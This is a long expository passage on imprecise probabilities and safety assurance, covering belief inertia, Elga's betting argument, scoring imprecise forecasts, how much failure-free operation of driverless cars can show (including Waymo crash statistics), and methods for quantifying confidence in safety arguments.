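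In 2018 the philosopher Aron Vallinder argued that belief inertia is far more general than these examples suggest. Many supporters of credal sets want to include every distribution compatible with the evidence. If they follow this principle strictly, the set will often contain distributions that the available evidence can hardly change, and they cannot remove those distributions for being inconvenient without abandoning the principle.

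Bradley answers that belief inertia does not affect a large class of credal sets, such as Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, whose range of probabilities starts out as wide as possible and narrows as data arrive. Inertia returns if the set has no upper limit on s, the number of imaginary earlier trials. A member with a million such trials, 1% of them successes, would still put the shuttle's detection rate at about 1.1% after 900 successes in 1,000 real trials. To avoid inertia, the set can leave the initial probability open but must limit s, which means assuming a minimum speed of learning.

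Precise Bayesians also need an assumption about learning. Bradley describes a person who considers heads and tails equally likely on each of two tosses, but is nearly certain that the results will differ. After seeing heads on the first toss, this person is almost sure that the second will be tails. These beliefs satisfy every law of probability, so ruling them out requires an assumption beyond coherence.

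### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that people with imprecise probabilities have no acceptable decision rule. He imagines offering someone two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one immediately after the other. The person knows about both bets from the start, cares only about money, and will not change their opinion about rain in between.

| | Gain if it rains | Gain if it stays dry | Expected gain if rain has probability p |
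|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | 15 | 15 − 25p |
| Bet B | 15 | −10 | 25p − 10 |
| Both bets | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Someone with a single probability p always accepts at least one bet, because A is favourable when p is below 0.6 and B when p is above 0.4. For someone whose range is 10% to 80%, the expected gain is between −5 and 12.5 for A and between −7.5 and 10 for B. Rules such as maximality, applied to each bet separately, allow this person to refuse A and then B, and so gain nothing, although accepting both would guarantee a gain of 5.

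Elga's example resembles the tickets that de Finetti and Savage used against Smith in 1962. The reply then was that a person should compare whole combinations of tickets. Elga makes this reply harder to give by offering the bets in sequence, and he considers several ways to prevent a person from refusing both.

One rule is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, here 45%. But then a ticket that pays $100 if it rains is worth exactly $45, and if the evidence is too vague to determine a probability, it is odd for the same evidence to determine a price. *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012) adds a further problem, which the philosopher Sarah Moss had pointed out to Elga. People who use the midpoint rule may bet in ways that match no single probability distribution. In the football example in the previous section, the midpoints for a win, a draw and a loss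 are about 0.417, 0.375 and 0.167, which add up to 0.958. Someone who sold a ticket on each result at these prices would collect 0.958 and have to pay out 1.

The person could also narrow their range to 60–80% after refusing A, which would make B attractive. Elga objects that the person's evidence about the weather has not changed. If choices changed probabilities in this way, someone who decided to wear a rain poncho would have to become more confident that it will rain.

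An agent could also refuse bet A and plan to accept bet B. Elga answers with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. B's possible gains and losses are the same whether or not she has refused A, so he sees no reason why her earlier refusal should affect what is rational now. This answer has less force against machines, because engineers can program a shuttle to keep to a plan without showing that a perfectly rational agent would want to keep to it.

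Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they think a decision rule can be legitimate even if it permits someone to refuse both bets. They also argue that Elga's reasoning, if it worked, would show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong a conclusion. Elga admits that he has no further argument for people who find refusing both bets acceptable, and only asks them to picture someone doing it.

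In his errata, Elga also concedes that he had overlooked a rule that passes his test. Suppose the person uses the worst-case rule and foresees their own later choices. If they accept A, they will also accept B, because holding both guarantees 5 while A alone could have an expected loss. If they refuse A, they will also refuse B and end up with 0. They therefore accept A and then B. But Elga notes that this rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. The ticket buyer who paid not to look at White's coin was following the same rule.

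### Scoring an imprecise forecast

The bets test whether a person's choices fit together. An auditor also needs to compare forecasts with outcomes, and to give forecasters a reason to report what they really think. For single probabilities, a strictly proper scoring rule does both. The best-known is the Brier score, which charges a forecaster who reports q a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. If the forecaster's real probability is p, the expected penalty is

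p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

This is lowest only when q = p, so the best report is always the probability one actually believes. Some other plausible scores do not have this property. If the penalty were the distance between the forecast and the outcome, someone who believed that the probability of a pedestrian was 27% would do best to report 0, which has an expected penalty of 0.27, compared with about 0.39 for reporting 27%.

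In 2012 Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no score consisting of a single real number is strictly proper for imprecise forecasts. Suppose we extend the Brier score to a forecaster who reports the range from 0 to 1, and give that report a penalty of 0.2 whether or not the event happens. Then someone whose real probability is 0.5 expects a penalty of 0.25 for saying so, and does better by claiming total ignorance. If we raise the penalty for the range to 0.3, a forecaster who really is ignorant does better by reporting 0.5, which always receives a penalty of 0.25. If we set it at exactly 0.25, the two reports always receive the same score, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer the honest one.

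Letting the penalty for a range depend on the outcome does not help. The Brier penalties for precise forecasts form a curve on a graph with the penalty if the event happens on one axis and the penalty if it does not on the other. The two penalties for a range give a point on the same graph. If the point is below the curve, some people with precise beliefs will report the range. If it is on the curve, some precise forecast always gets the same penalty as the range. If it is above the curve, some precise forecast scores at least as well whether or not the event happens.

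Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proposed a score with several ranked parts, where a later part matters only if the earlier ones are tied. Such a score can be strictly proper for people who use the worst-case rule, but an auditor no longer has a single number to average over many forecasts.

Philosophers drew different conclusions from the theorem. Joyce had defended two ideas, that rational beliefs are those that aim at accuracy and that beliefs should often be imprecise. Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler argued that these conflict if accuracy is measured by a single number and every rational person must expect their own beliefs to be strictly more accurate than any alternative. Joyce would give up the single number, while Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would allow ties, so that a person need only expect that no other beliefs would be more accurate. Miriam Schoenfield argued that anyone who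 cares only about accuracy cannot be required to have imprecise beliefs, because some precise belief will always be at least as accurate. Her argument leaves open other reasons for using a range of probabilities, such as showing an inspector how little evidence there is.

In 2024 Christian Fröhlich and Robert Williamson generalised proper scoring and calibration to sets of probabilities. Both depend on the decision the forecast will be used for and on a set of distributions that the data might come from. One approach is to score the action that has the best worst-case result for the reported set. With the Brier score as the loss, ranges of 15% to 49% and 40% to 49% for the probability of a pedestrian both lead to the same action as a single probability of 49%, the value in each range nearest to one half. The two ranges therefore always receive the same score, so an auditor could not use it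 to check whether the lower end was honest. Fröhlich and Williamson also found that good scores and good calibration, which go together for precise forecasts, do not always go together for imprecise ones.

In 2025, Anurag Singh, Siu Lun Chau and Krikamol Muandet proposed a method for getting forecasters to report their ranges honestly. The decision-maker first tells the forecaster the possible rules for turning a range into a single probability, one of which will be picked at random. For example, an auditor could announce that a coin toss will decide whether to score the lower or the upper end of the range, using the Brier score. Suppose the forecaster's range is 15% to 49%, and they judge each possible report by whichever end of their own range the coin selects. Their best report is then 15% to 49%. But a forecaster who privately settles on 27% for both cases would do best to report 27%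 at both ends, so the method gets an honest range only from people who accept the auditor's way of turning it into a single probability.

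## What failure-free operation can show, 1993–2026

An auditor can score the shuttle's pedestrian forecasts because thousands of them can be checked against outcomes every night. Serious accidents should be so rare that an inspector has none to count, so the main evidence is a record of operation without failure. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed the limits of such evidence in one paper, and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University, London, did so in another. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), they concluded that some systems have to be so reliable that no feasible amount of failure-free testing could give enough confidence in them by itself.

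Passenger aircraft are the usual example. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the combined working lives of all aircraft of a type. Those lives can total a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the failure rate must be no higher than about one per billion hours. A billion hours of testing would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies of the system running in parallel.

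### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each demand, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n demands without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If the failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n demands falls to 5% when np is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20). So about 3/p demands without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. For a rate of one in 1,000, the exact number is 2,995 demands.

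In this rule, 95% confidence means that a system with a failure rate of p or more would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that this particular system is better than p, which also depends on how plausible a good system was before the test.

A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior can calculate such probabilities. As the first section explained, after n successes in n trials the next trial succeeds with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). The one after that then succeeds with probability (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. When we multiply n of these fractions together, nearly everything cancels:

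P(n more successes) = (n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × 2n/(2n + 1) = (n + 1)/(2n + 1)

This is just over one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has only about an even chance of running for another year without failing. To have a 95% chance of running for a given period without failing, it must already have run without failing for 19 times as long.

### Miles without a death

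In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the rule of three to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

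Showing that the cars are better than human drivers is much harder. The RAND study estimated that showing a 20% improvement would take about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the better cars about 43, roughly the smallest difference distinguishable from chance at this confidence level.

Waymo's driverless taxis have now driven almost as far as the smaller of these distances. The company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, which is standard for counts of rare events, and assume that the human crash rate is known.

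| Crashes with | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

An earlier journal article by Waymo's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles. It found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, with an interval from 87% to 99%.

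These intervals allow for chance but not for errors in the comparison. The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on non-freeway roads in the same counties, including people who are drunk or tired. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, but it has no data to adjust for the time of day. It also assumes that police never hear about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, which is still large.

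An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, supports the main result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers, close to Waymo's own figure. For all crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police, the reduction was 68% overall but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo publishes its mileage.

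These results do not settle the question that Kalra and Paddock asked. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths over that distance would fall just short of 95% confidence that the cars are no worse. Waymo does not report deaths separately and says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. The three crashes in the last row of the table are strong evidence about serious injuries and deaths combined, but deaths are a small part of that total, and a system could greatly reduce the total while doing less well on deaths.

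When Waymo's fleet was smaller, the safety engineer Philip Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need about 20 years without a death to match average human drivers. He called the company's claims to be saving lives "hype". Waymo now drives millions of miles a week, so mileage is no longer the obstacle he described. It would still have to drive those miles without a death, and a larger fleet has more chances of a fatal crash.

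### Reasoning from one defensible belief

Aircraft makers do get their systems certified, and the safety record of airliners suggests their confidence is justified. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute this to how much engineers know about a system before they test it. The uniform prior leaves out this knowledge. It gives only one chance in 1,000 that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, which is far too pessimistic for a simple, carefully checked device. But an inspector who replaces it with another complete distribution has to defend every detail of the new one, and with no failures in the data, those details can determine the result.

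Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two beliefs from the inspector. It uses the credal set of all prior distributions consistent with those beliefs and derives the worst conclusion that any of them would give.

Suppose the shuttle has a separate emergency-stop unit with simple software. The inspector is 90% confident that the unit has no fault that could stop it from working, and is willing to say nothing about the other 10%. If there is a fault, let q be the probability that it causes a failure on any one demand. After n demands without a failure, Bayes' rule gives

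P(next demand fails) = 0.1 × q × (1 − q)ⁿ / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)ⁿ]

The table shows what happens after 1,000 demands for several values of q.

| Failure rate if there is a fault | Chance that a faulty unit passes all 1,000 | Probability of a fault afterwards | Chance that the next demand fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 0.0005% | 0.005 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3.9% | 3.9 in 100,000 |
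| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 9.1% | 0.9 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 9.9% | 0.1 in 100,000 |

The test would almost certainly have revealed a fault that causes frequent failures. It could easily have missed one that causes very few, but such a fault adds little danger. The worst case is in between, at a failure rate of about 1/n.

Spreading the 10% over several failure rates cannot make the result any worse. To see this, pick a number t and ask whether some prior makes the chance of failure on the next demand greater than t. Rearranging Bayes' rule shows that this happens exactly when the average of

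(x − t) × (1 − x)ⁿ

over the prior is positive, where x is the failure rate. The 90% belief in a faultless unit contributes a fixed −0.9t. The other 10% contributes an average over whatever failure rates it covers, and an average can never exceed its largest term. So the most damaging prior puts the whole 10% on the single rate where that term is largest.

After 1,000 demands without a failure, the chance that the next one fails is therefore at most about 4 in 100,000, whatever the inspector believes about the faults. The uniform prior gives about 1 in 1,000, which is 25 times as high.

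For longer predictions, Bloomfield and Rushby use an example with 95% prior confidence that a system has no critical faults. They conclude that n hours without failure make another 10 × n likely. The chance is about 96% in the worst case, compared with 9% from a uniform prior. But most of that 96% comes from the prior, since a faultless system never fails and the chance was therefore at least 95% before any testing.

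The test gives more assurance about short periods of operation. In the same example, the worst-case chance of getting through another n hours is almost 99%. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how to use this for a new type of aircraft, which at first needs assurance only for a few aircraft over a few months. Operation in those months then provides evidence for the next, longer period. They suggest that 10,000 hours of initial testing might be enough. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026), other researchers have developed a similar scheme of gradual deployment for driverless vehicles.

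### Driverless vehicles

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that nobody can expect the software of a whole driverless vehicle to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning to do a complicated job. For such a vehicle, Zhao and colleagues replace the belief in a faultless system with a weaker one, in which the assessor has confidence θ that the vehicle's rate of fatal failures per mile is no higher than a very low target ε.

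To find the confidence that the rate is below some less demanding limit p, the worst prior places the favourable belief exactly at ε and the doubt just above p. After n miles without a death, Bayes' rule in its odds form gives

posterior odds = θ/(1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε))

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε at a hundredth of that. With 90% prior confidence, the odds start at 9 to 1 and must grow by a factor of 2.1 to reach 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence. This takes 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. With 10% prior confidence, the odds must grow by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. The conservative method and the rule of three require the same distance when prior confidence is about 50%.

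The large saving at 90% requires a strong prior belief. An assessor who is 90% sure that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers is already at least 90% sure that it is no worse than they are. The 69 million miles raise that figure by only five percentage points. No number of further miles can support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor has never ruled out that the true rate is exactly ε.

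The amount of testing becomes practical for less demanding targets. If the inspector is already 90% confident that the shuttle's failure rate is no more than one in 10,000 demands, she needs about 830 demands without a failure to reach 95% confidence in a limit of one in 1,000, compared with 2,995 under the rule of three. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes the method because high prior confidence could make road testing feasible.

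The required mileage rises sharply after a death. Zhao and colleagues assume that no vehicle can have a rate below one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres and engines can fail even if the software is perfect. With a death on record, the assessor's 90% sits at this lower bound in the worst prior, instead of at ε. A death is almost impossible at that rate, so it counts very heavily against the favourable belief. By their formula, one death raises the mileage needed to show that a vehicle matches human drivers from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. In their own example, with a limit 20% below the human rate and 43 deaths on record, the requirement is 79 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion from a uniform prior.

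These larger numbers depend on the assumed best achievable rate, which hardly anyone can check. If that rate were one death in 10¹² miles, the 79 billion would fall to about 45 billion. The method is still conservative for the beliefs the assessor has stated, but a belief that seemed unimportant when there were no deaths can largely determine the result once deaths occur.

An assessor also has to find the worst prior again for each new question. In the emergency-stop example, someone asking how confident to be in a limit of one in 10,000 should put the 10% doubt just above that rate. If they used the same prior to predict the chance of failure on the next demand, they would get 0.9 in 100,000 (see table), but the true worst case is more than four times as high. Zhao and colleagues warn that such mistakes always make the system look safer than the assessor's beliefs justify.

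### Where the prior confidence comes from

The method depends on the assessor's starting confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this on the fraction of earlier systems, developed and checked in the same way, that turned out to have no dangerous faults after long use. This works best for small safety units, such as a monitor that brings the vehicle to a safe halt, because they can avoid machine learning and engineers can verify them by established methods. There is much less history for software that learns from data. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, by Dong, Huang and colleagues, notes that the earlier work on combining prior knowledge about a system with road tests did not discuss where to obtain that knowledge, and proposes a source for learned components.

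Simulation can raise the starting confidence too, but only as far as the assessor trusts the simulator. Assessors also risk counting evidence twice. If engineers became 90% confident partly because the vehicle had done well on the road, they cannot use the same miles again in Bayes' rule.

### Independent demands and complete records

The formulas assume that demands are independent of each other. But a detector that examines the same street many times a second faces nearly the same problem each time, so 1,000 successes may amount to far fewer independent ones. Salako and Muhammad call the independence assumption "only approximate, at best".

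Even a small doubt about whether the tests were independent can greatly raise the worst-case chance of failure. Suppose the inspector allows a 5% chance that the emergency-stop tests were so alike that the first result determined the other 999. A faulty unit could then pass all 1,000 by passing once, even if it fails on half of the demands in real use. The worst-case chance of failure on the next demand in new conditions rises from 4 in 100,000 to about 140 in 100,000, which is higher than the figure obtained from the uniform prior for independent tests. Engineers can reduce this doubt by varying the tests.

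*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* studies such dependence within conservative Bayesian inference and finds, surprisingly, that a failure in the record can allow confidence to grow to certainty as testing continues. An unbroken run of successes could occur because every test merely repeated the first one, and a failure among the successes rules that out. However, more failures still require more testing, and consecutive failures require even more.

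Operating records can also omit how many failures were dangerous. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that either lets a driverless car continue or intervenes. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two failures to intervene, which a log might record only as "four failures". They prove worst-case limits with and without the breakdown, and show that an assessor who tries to use the coarser log cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

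Sometimes even the detailed record depends on a model. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and Salako and Muhammad's method treats that reconstruction as correct.

### A changed vehicle or a changed road

Driverless vehicles rarely stay the same long enough to build up the record these methods need. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions of its software. The company argues that pooling them is the right way to measure its overall effect on road safety, and says it judges each new version through a separate safety framework and safety case before release. That approach is reasonable, but it means an inspector cannot credit the latest version with all 271.3 million miles.

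Zhao and colleagues ask how much of a vehicle's record carries over when it moves from city A to city B, or when a new version replaces it. Suppose a vehicle has driven 69 million miles in city A without a death, enough for 95% confidence that it matches human drivers there. If the assessor is certain that city B is no more dangerous for the vehicle, the vehicle needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles in city B. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the 69 million needed in city A.

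The assessor asks for more testing despite the favourable evidence because the assessment of city A started from 90% confidence in the vehicle's safety there, while for city B the assessor has stated only a belief about how the two cities compare. Driving much further in city A can even make matters worse, because a longer perfect record there more strongly favours the possibility that the vehicle is nearly flawless in city A but not quite safe enough in city B.

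Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, add a direct belief about the new conditions. In their example, a vehicle has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. The assessor is 80% confident that its failure rate is below one in 10,000 scenarios in each period, and 90% confident that the summer rate is no higher than the winter one. Given these beliefs, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit of further winter driving levels off.

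They base the 90% on a count of difficult scenarios, which make up 14% of the total in winter and 9% in summer. The count makes the belief plausible but does not determine the 90% figure. A vehicle trained and tested mostly in the rain might have trouble with low sun or crowds of cyclists, which a count of known difficulties could miss. Before reusing the winter record, an inspector would want at least some summer tests of conditions that winter did not provide.

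## Putting numbers on confidence in a safety argument, 2001–2026

A record of failure-free operation supports only part of a safety case. The shuttle's developer must also show that the list of hazards is complete, that the brakes work in the wet, and that the test scenes resemble the route. Suppose the top claim is true only if ten such subclaims are all true, and the inspector has 95% confidence in each. Her confidence in the top claim depends on how her doubts about the subclaims are related.

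If the subclaims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. But the doubts may have a common source. If her only worry is that the team behind all the evidence was careless, the subclaims may be true together or false together, and the answer is 0.95. At the other extreme, no two subclaims can be false at once. The ten doubts of 5% then add up to 50%, and the answer is 0.50. An inspector who doesn't know how the subclaims are related can conclude only that the probability is between 0.50 and 0.95. Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. For n subclaims with confidences c₁ to cₙ, they are

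lowest = max(0, c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ − (n − 1))

highest = the smallest of c₁, c₂, …, cₙ

With twenty subclaims at 95%, confidence in the top claim can range from 0% to 95%. To guarantee 95% confidence in a top claim with ten subclaims, the inspector would need 99.5% confidence in each. Real arguments are much larger. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) lists six published arguments, which contain an average of 370 claims, items of evidence and recorded doubts.

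Researchers have therefore looked for ways to calculate a narrower answer by using more information about the argument. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve proposals in a review for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or closely related methods, and one used weighted averages.

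### Bayesian networks that follow the argument

In 2007 Bev Littlewood and David Wright used a Bayesian network to study how much confidence a second line of support adds to the first. Their simplified argument combined testing with formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. A network suits this question because it can represent what the two lines have in common. If both rely on the same specification, for instance, an error in it undermines both.

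In 2011, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed a general method for assessing safety cases with Bayesian networks, something Littlewood and Wright had not offered. An analyst lists the sources of doubt in an argument and rates each on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high" confidence. The network copies the structure of the argument, and confidence in each claim is a weighted average of confidence in the claims below it. But the diagram of an argument doesn't show which subclaims depend on one another, so a network copied from it doesn't either. Bloomfield and Rushby object that this method has the complexity of Bayesian networks without their main advantage.

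Chris Hobbs and Martin Lloyd suggested in 2012 that the network could replace the usual diagram altogether. For claims that need several premises, they used a rule called noisy-AND, under which a missing premise lowers confidence in the conclusion without necessarily reducing it to zero. One of their examples concerns a product's safety manual and whether it gives developers the information they need. It should define the constraints on development, the scope of the product and the product's safe state. If the constraints are missing, the probability that developers have enough information is multiplied by 0.4. The factor is 0.6 for a missing scope and 0.2 for a missing safe state. An analyst who is 80% sure of the constraints, 80% sure of the scope and certain of the safe state gets

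(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4) × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6) × 1 = 0.88 × 0.92 = 0.81

An ordinary "and" would give 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The extra 0.17 comes entirely from an expert's judgments, the 0.4 and the 0.6. Graydon and Holloway also point out that the rule leaves a 20% chance that developers have enough information when the manual defines no safe state, and they could not work out what that 20% would mean to someone deciding whether to go ahead.

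### Keeping lack of evidence separate

Dempster–Shafer methods separately record evidence for a claim, evidence against it and lack of evidence. In the method Łukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski published between 2008 and 2011, reviewers give a decision on a claim, from "rejectable" to "acceptable", and their confidence in that decision, from none to "for sure". The method converts these ratings into belief and plausibility values. When a conclusion needs all its premises, the method multiplies the premises' belief values.

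Cyra and Górski also tested their method on 31 master's students, who assessed short arguments. When students assessed the same argument twice, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 steps on the scale, depending on the type of argument. The method's answers differed from the students' by 0.7 to 1.1 steps, so it predicted the students' answers about as well as their own earlier answers did. However, Cyra and Górski had used the same data to tune the method, and the students may have judged the arguments badly.

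Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues (2013) ask how far each item of evidence is sufficient, how far it is insufficient, and how much remains uncertain. They use Dempster's rule to combine independent support for the same claim, and a weighted average to combine claims about different hazards. Jérémie Guiochet and colleagues (2015) leave out disbelief, which simplifies the calculation but gives the analyst no way to record evidence against a claim. In a later version by Yassir Idmessaoud, Didier Dubois and Guiochet, analysts rate both the evidence and the reasoning. For each premise, they judge how strongly its truth would support the conclusion and how strongly its falsity would count against it.

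Subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed from the late 1990s, uses a closely related representation. An opinion about a claim consists of a belief b, a disbelief d and an uncertainty u, which add up to 1, together with a base rate a. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, give the formulas for turning r favourable and s unfavourable observations into an opinion:

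b = r / T, d = s / T, u = W / T, where the total T is r + s plus a constant W

W is usually 2. Nine successes in ten trials then give a belief of 9/12 = 0.75, a disbelief of 1/12 = 0.083 and an uncertainty of 2/12 = 0.167.

When someone needs a single probability, the base rate a sets the share of the uncertainty u that is added to the belief b, giving b + a × u. With a base rate of 1/2, this is 0.75 + 0.083 = 0.833, the same 83% that a uniform prior gave. The belief, 0.75, and the belief plus the uncertainty, 0.917, are the two ends of Walley's range for the same test. For simple counts, subjective logic is therefore equivalent to Walley's model, and its W is as hard to justify as his s. It does add rules for carrying belief, disbelief and uncertainty through an argument.

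One of these rules, cumulative fusion, combines opinions from independent sources about the same claim. When both opinions come from counts, it gives the same result as adding the counts. If a second team also finds nine successes in ten trials, the total of 18 in 20 gives a belief of 0.82 and reduces the uncertainty from 0.167 to 0.091. But if the second team used the same ten scenes, the rule counts them twice, and the resulting opinion doesn't show the mistake.

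### Counting the doubts removed

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University developed eliminative argumentation between about 2013 and 2015. Engineers using this method list the reasons a safety claim might be false, called defeaters, and try to eliminate each one instead of collecting support for the claim. They can then report, for example, that they have eliminated eight of the ten defeaters they identified.

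This score can't be read as an 80% probability, because one of the two remaining doubts might be fatal, or both might be trivial. The score also falls when someone thinks of a new doubt, so a team that searches hard can look worse than one that hardly searches. The list of doubts is more useful than the count because it shows a reviewer what the developers considered and what is still open. A safety argument for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage contains 105 defeaters and nine further doubts marked as unresolved, according to the figures in Diemert and Weber.

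### Twelve methods and their counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the published example for each of the twelve methods, then changed it to see whether the result stayed plausible. They found counterexamples for nine. Two of the other three papers had no worked example to reproduce, and the third, by Hobbs and Lloyd, was too unclear to vary fairly. *Safety Science* published a journal version of the review in 2017.

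Their first counterexample uses Ayoub's method on a system with 21 hazards. Each of the first 20 has a formal proof with a sufficiency of 0.800, and the last has other evidence that comes to 0.815. The method averages them:

(20 × 0.800 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.801

Now suppose someone discovers that the engineers entered the wrong premises for one proof, so it does not show what it was meant to show. The sufficiency of that evidence drops to 0.050:

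(19 × 0.800 + 0.050 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765

A hazard that may be completely uncontrolled has lowered the result by less than four points. The top claim is that *all* the hazards are under control. Under the Fréchet bounds, that claim cannot be more credible than its least credible part, so the figure should be at most 0.050.

The average also depends on how the engineers list the hazards. If they combine the first 19 into one hazard with the same evidence, the result after the faulty proof is (0.800 + 0.050 + 0.815)/3 = 0.555. (The review prints 0.079 because it divides by 21 instead of 3, which exaggerates the effect.) Weighting hazards by risk would solve this problem, because splitting a hazard would also split its weight, but it would not solve the first problem.

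The second counterexample comes from a Bayesian network that Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng published in 2012. The system is supposed to be safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B, which is a good reason only if there are no other serious hazards. With 99.9% confidence that the list of hazards is complete, the network gives 90.0% confidence in safety. With 0.1%, it still gives 86.4%. These results and the original one, 89.46% for a confidence of 85%, all fit the same line:

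confidence in safety = 0.864 + 0.036 × confidence that the list is complete

Someone who was sure that the list was incomplete would therefore lose only 3.6 percentage points of confidence.

Multiplication can have the opposite effect. In another of the review's examples, a reviewer using Cyra and Górski's method is certain that four hazards are under control, has very high confidence about 13 and high confidence about three. The method returns "very low confidence" that the system is safe. Graydon and Holloway call this implausible, but this objection is weaker than the other two, because 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, have only a 36% chance of all being true. If that seems too low, the claims may not be independent, or our intuitions about long lists may be wrong.

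Other counterexamples show that a method can lose information before it calculates anything. A network from the 1990s project SERENE derives safety from the frequency and severity of failures. In the review's example, two systems have the same four frequencies and the same four severities, but the worst failure is among the rarest in one system and the most common in the other. The second system has about a million times the expected harm, yet the network rates them equally safe because it doesn't record which severity goes with which frequency. Another method's questionnaire includes a question about whether there is "information on the competency of the personnel", so a long record of incompetence would count as a yes.

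The review accepts that a method may work well in most cases even if it fails in extreme ones. But it says that only experiments or historical studies could show that a method works well, and it found very little such evidence. Apart from the experiment with students, there was a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed, after watching a presentation about a method, that it would make assessments more accurate, though nobody had measured its accuracy. The review suggests some basic checks: whether different people get similar results from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for one system get similar results, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

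### Judging the logic before the numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby published a reply in December 2025. In their approach, Assurance 2.0, reviewers first look for defeaters and resolve them, then check that the subclaims are true and logically imply the claim above them. They calculate confidence only for an argument that passes. The faulty proof would have stopped the assessment, as would a list of hazards that was almost certainly incomplete.

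Their earlier method always multiplied confidences or added up doubts. They now think this gives confidence figures too low to be useful in a large argument, and that the calculation should depend on why a claim has several subclaims. The table applies their formulas to three subclaims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

| Relation between the subclaims | Calculation | Confidence in the claim above |
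|---|---|---|
| All needed, connection unknown | lower Fréchet bound | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | product | 0.61 |
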